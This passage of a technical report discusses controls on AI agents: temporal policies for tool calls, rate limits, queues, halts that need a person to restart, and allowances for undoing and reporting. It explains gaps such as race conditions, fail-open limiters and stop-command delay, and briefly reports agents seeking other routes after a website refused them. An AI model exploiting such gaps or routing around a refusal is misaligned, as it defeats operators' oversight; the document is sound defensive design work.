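Dogwood keeps separate records of requests and completed calls, and a developer who counts completed calls brings back the race between parallel calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an example from the release in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third transfer.

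AWS's example of a single-use approval seems to have a similar weakness. It allows a transfer if someone has given approval in the past hour and no transfer has completed since. The rule has to count only completed transfers, because otherwise the request being checked would block itself. But if the agent sends two transfers in quick succession, the gateway could check the second before the first completes and allow both on one approval. AWS advises finishing each action before starting one that depends on it, which leaves the timing to the agent. A safer design gives each approval a number that the payment service accepts only once.

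Two other sample rules are wrong in the copy of AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) that the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school republished. The post describes an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. One rule should cap trades at $60,000 per session, but it adds up requests for market prices, not trades. The other should block trades when the agent has had no contact with an adviser for 15 minutes, but it permits them only when there has been no contact in that time.

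A tester could catch the first mistake by attempting trades worth more than $60,000, and the second by attempting a single trade just after contact with the adviser. Testing matters more in Dogwood because, as InfoQ reports, rules that refer to history can't be analyzed automatically the way Cedar's rules can. The free version of Dogwood's interpreter is only for trying out the language, so anyone who builds a working system on it has to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated records and durable storage.

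### Separating the agent from its effects at GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a design that comes close to the first requirement for a reference monitor. The agent can only read. To create a report, post a comment or start another workflow, it has to go through a separate system that checks and limits these actions.

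The strictest limits apply to actions that start more agents. By default, a run can assign one task to another agent and start one other workflow. If each agent could start three more, the fifth generation would have 243 agents, whereas a maximum of one keeps every generation to one agent. The chain could still go on indefinitely, so it also needs a limit on its total length or duration. GitHub has an optional setting that stops a workflow from running its agent after a set time. Reports and comments that an agent creates don't trigger further workflows, which prevents another kind of loop.

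GitHub also imposes a fixed delay of 10 seconds between assignments to agents and 5 seconds between workflow starts. Users can't switch these delays off. They smooth out bursts but still allow up to 360 assignments and 720 starts an hour, so the caps are the main limit on total volume.

Another control limits how often a person can start a workflow, for example five times an hour, and cancels any run over the limit. According to GitHub's documentation as of May 2026, people who can write to the repository are exempt by default. The exemption makes sense if the limit is meant to stop strangers from triggering costly runs by posting comments. But it also exempts a faulty script that runs under a developer's account, so an operator worried about accidents should remove it.

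### What the Model Context Protocol asks

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes servers responsible for rate-limiting tool calls but leaves the number, window and counter key to the developer. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, requests over the web must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, which are sent ahead of the content (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can then count calls by tool without reading the content. For the count to be right, the server must reject any request whose header and content name different tools.

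The new revision also removes the protocol's own sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to link several calls now issues an identifier, which the model passes as an ordinary argument. The limiter should key its counter to the verified login rather than this identifier, because the model can leave the identifier out or ask for a new one.

Confirmations can also inflate the count. If a tool needs an answer from the user, the server now returns a question, and the agent's software resends the original call with the answer. A limiter that counts requests would record one confirmed email as two. It should match the second request to the first, or count each email just before it is sent.

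Model Context Protocol (2026) also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An agent that works overnight will usually have nobody there to do so.

### What the AgentWall test shows

Aravind tested AgentWall's rate limit with a script that made 35 calls to run a command within 60 seconds, under a limit of 30. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and its log recorded the same result. AgentWall's author wrote all 14 tests, including this one.

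The test shows that the limiter counts and that it refuses at the right number, but almost any limiter would pass it. A fixed window would pass if the calls didn't cross a reset, even though it allows 60 calls around one. A limiter without a lock would pass because the calls came one after another. So would a limiter that loses its count at every restart, because the script didn't restart it. A more useful set of tests would be:

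- 30 calls just before a reset and 30 just after it
- 35 calls at the same moment
- 20 calls, a forced restart and another 15 calls
- 20 calls through one tool and 15 through another with the same effect

In each case, a strict limit of 30 should let through exactly 30, provided all the calls fall within 60 seconds.

### Five responses at the limit

Suppose an agent has sent 20 emails in the past hour under a limit of 20 and proposes another.

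| Response | What happens to the email | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a retry time | It doesn't go out, and the agent may try again in 12 minutes | Short waits | The agent keeps trying |
| Queue | It goes out when there is room | Work that can wait | It is out of date by then |
| Slow down | Earlier emails had already gone out further apart, to delay reaching the limit | Busy but normal periods | A loop continues, only slower |
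| Ask a person | It waits for a decision | Rare and costly actions | People approve without looking |
| Halt | It doesn't go out, and the agent stops | Loops and repeated breaches | A task stays half finished |

A queue needs a maximum length. If the agent proposes 30 emails an hour and 20 go out, 80 are waiting after eight hours, and the last of them goes out four hours later. By then, a customer may read that a parcel will arrive "this afternoon" when it has already come. Each queued email should have an expiry time, and before sending it, the software should check again that the agent is allowed to send it. Stopping the agent must also empty the queue, or a runaway agent's emails will keep going out after someone has shut it down.

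AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents down during sustained heavy use and halting individual runaway sessions. This division is sensible because slowing a loop reduces its hourly cost but doesn't end it. Ye and Tan describe two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. At a tenth of the speed, they would still have spent $4,700 in that time on unneeded work.

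It is hard to tell a runaway session from a busy one. AWS suggests thresholds for steps and spending in each session. Repetition is another useful sign. An agent that sends the same customer 20 nearly identical emails is probably stuck, but if it sends different answers to 20 different customers, it is probably just busy.

Asking a person works only if the questions are rare. Aravind acknowledges that users may approve unsafe actions, especially under time pressure, and that people will switch off a program that asks about every small step. The question should give the person enough information to judge the request, such as how many emails the agent has sent, to whom, and its reason for sending more. An approval should cover a fixed number, such as ten more emails in the next hour, and no answer should count as a refusal. RATION asks the model itself instead of a person.

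### Retry storms

After a refusal, an agent may try again. If each model turn takes three seconds and the agent retries at every turn, it makes 240 useless but paid model calls during a 12-minute wait. The software around the model should therefore do the waiting. It can hold the call until the retry time without involving the model, or tell the model once that email is unavailable until then and remove the email tool from its list.

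Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose the network library tries each call three times, the agent framework runs the library up to three times, and the model generates the same email call three times. The service can then receive 27 requests for one email. Only one layer should retry, and it should stop after a few attempts.

Many agents retrying together cause a different problem, because the limiter has to handle extra attempts. Suppose 30 agents each have one email to send under a shared limit of 10 a minute, and the log is full until second 119. If the limiter gives all 30 a retry time of second 119, it accepts ten emails then and rejects the other 20 agents until second 179. It then accepts ten more and rejects the last ten agents until second 239, so it handles 60 attempts for 30 emails. If it instead assigns ten agents to each of those three times, it handles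 only 30 attempts. A common alternative is to add a random delay to each agent's waiting time, which needs no coordination but can leave some capacity unused.

Retry times still help a great deal. Without them, the 30 agents might try every second, which comes to 1,800 attempts a minute.

The refusal should also discourage the agent from looking for another way to do the same thing, as agents sometimes did in tests by Du and colleagues when a website refused them. A message such as "email limit reached, all email tools are unavailable until 15:12" is clearer than a bare error code. The message is only a soft limit, so the limiter still has to count actions taken by every route.

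### Stopping until a person restarts the agent

Financial regulators in the European Union have required a strict form of halt for years. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a throttle that controls how many times a trading strategy runs. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

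In this report's terms, this kind of halt is closer to a budget or a circuit breaker than to a rate limit, because trading never resumes just because time has passed. The rule doesn't set the number of executions, so each firm must choose its own. The rule also isn't evidence of how well such a halt would work for AI agents, whose work varies far more than a trading strategy's. A bank can define what counts as one execution of a strategy, but repeated attempts by an agent stuck on a task may be harder to count because the agent may word each one differently.

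The requirement that a particular person restart the system is easy to copy, and it solves a problem with ordinary rate limits. If the limit is 20 emails an hour, an agent stuck in a loop can keep sending them all weekend without anyone having to look at it. An operator could have the limiter refuse emails as usual, send an alert after three refusals in an hour, and halt the agent after ten. A named person would then have to read the log before restarting the agent. The count must carry over, as with any restart.

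Requiring a person to restart the agent after every refusal would be excessive. An agent that reaches its limit once on a busy afternoon has probably done nothing wrong, and a staff member who has to restart it every day will soon do so without reading the log.

### Tasks cut off halfway

A limit can cause damage if it stops an agent between two steps that belong together. Suppose an agent handles a refund by marking the order as refunded, sending the money and emailing the customer. If the limiter refuses the second step, the shop's records show a refund that the customer never received. The next agent to look at the order will think the money has been sent.

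The limiter can prevent this by reserving calls for the whole task at the start. If the refund needs three calls and only two remain, the refund shouldn't begin. The same kind of reservation stops parallel calls from exceeding a budget. It works for tasks with a known number of steps but not for open-ended ones, where the agent finds out what it needs as it goes.

The developer can arrange the steps of a task so that a stop partway through does less harm. For a refund, the agent could first mark the order as "refund in progress", then send the money, and only then mark it as refunded. If the limiter stops the agent after the first step, anyone reading the record can tell that the refund isn't finished. The software should also save the step the agent has reached, so that the agent can resume without sending the money twice.

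Time limits need the same care. By default, GitHub stops an agent's step after 20 minutes, even if the agent hasn't finished. This seems unlikely to leave a repository half changed, because GitHub's agents can't write to it directly. But an agent that changes a database as it works could be stopped with only some of its changes made.

### Separate allowances for stopping, undoing and reporting

Some actions become more important once an agent has reached its limit. Suppose an agent is allowed to make three changes an hour to a company's network, and the third cuts off an office. Restoring the old setting is also a change, so the limiter blocks it, and the office stays offline for up to an hour.

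Undoing a change therefore needs its own allowance, with tight conditions so that the agent can't use it to make new changes. The software saves the old setting before each change, and the agent may restore that setting once. If the agent makes three changes in an hour, it can undo each of them once, for at most three restorations. Undoing a change must not restore the allowance that the change used, or the agent could switch between two settings indefinitely.

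Emails are different because they can't be recalled once sent. Correcting 20 wrong emails takes 20 more, and an agent that got the first ones wrong may get the corrections wrong too, so a person should approve them first.

Stopping an agent should never depend on the agent's own allowance. The operator's stop command should go directly to the software that runs the agent and to the gateway. AWS customers can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway. In that time the accounting agent, at about 250 calls a minute, could make about 125 more calls. These limits also fail open by default, which means they let calls through when the limiter fails, so an operator should cancel the agent's credentials as well.

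Reports need their own allowance, because an agent that has used up its email limit can't email the operator about it. The limiter itself should send the first alert, since an agent in a loop may not detect that anything is wrong. If the agent can also report problems, it should use a separate tool with a fixed recipient and its own limit, such as five reports an hour. The tool should combine repeated reports into one message with a count, so that a thousand identical errors don't hide a more important one.
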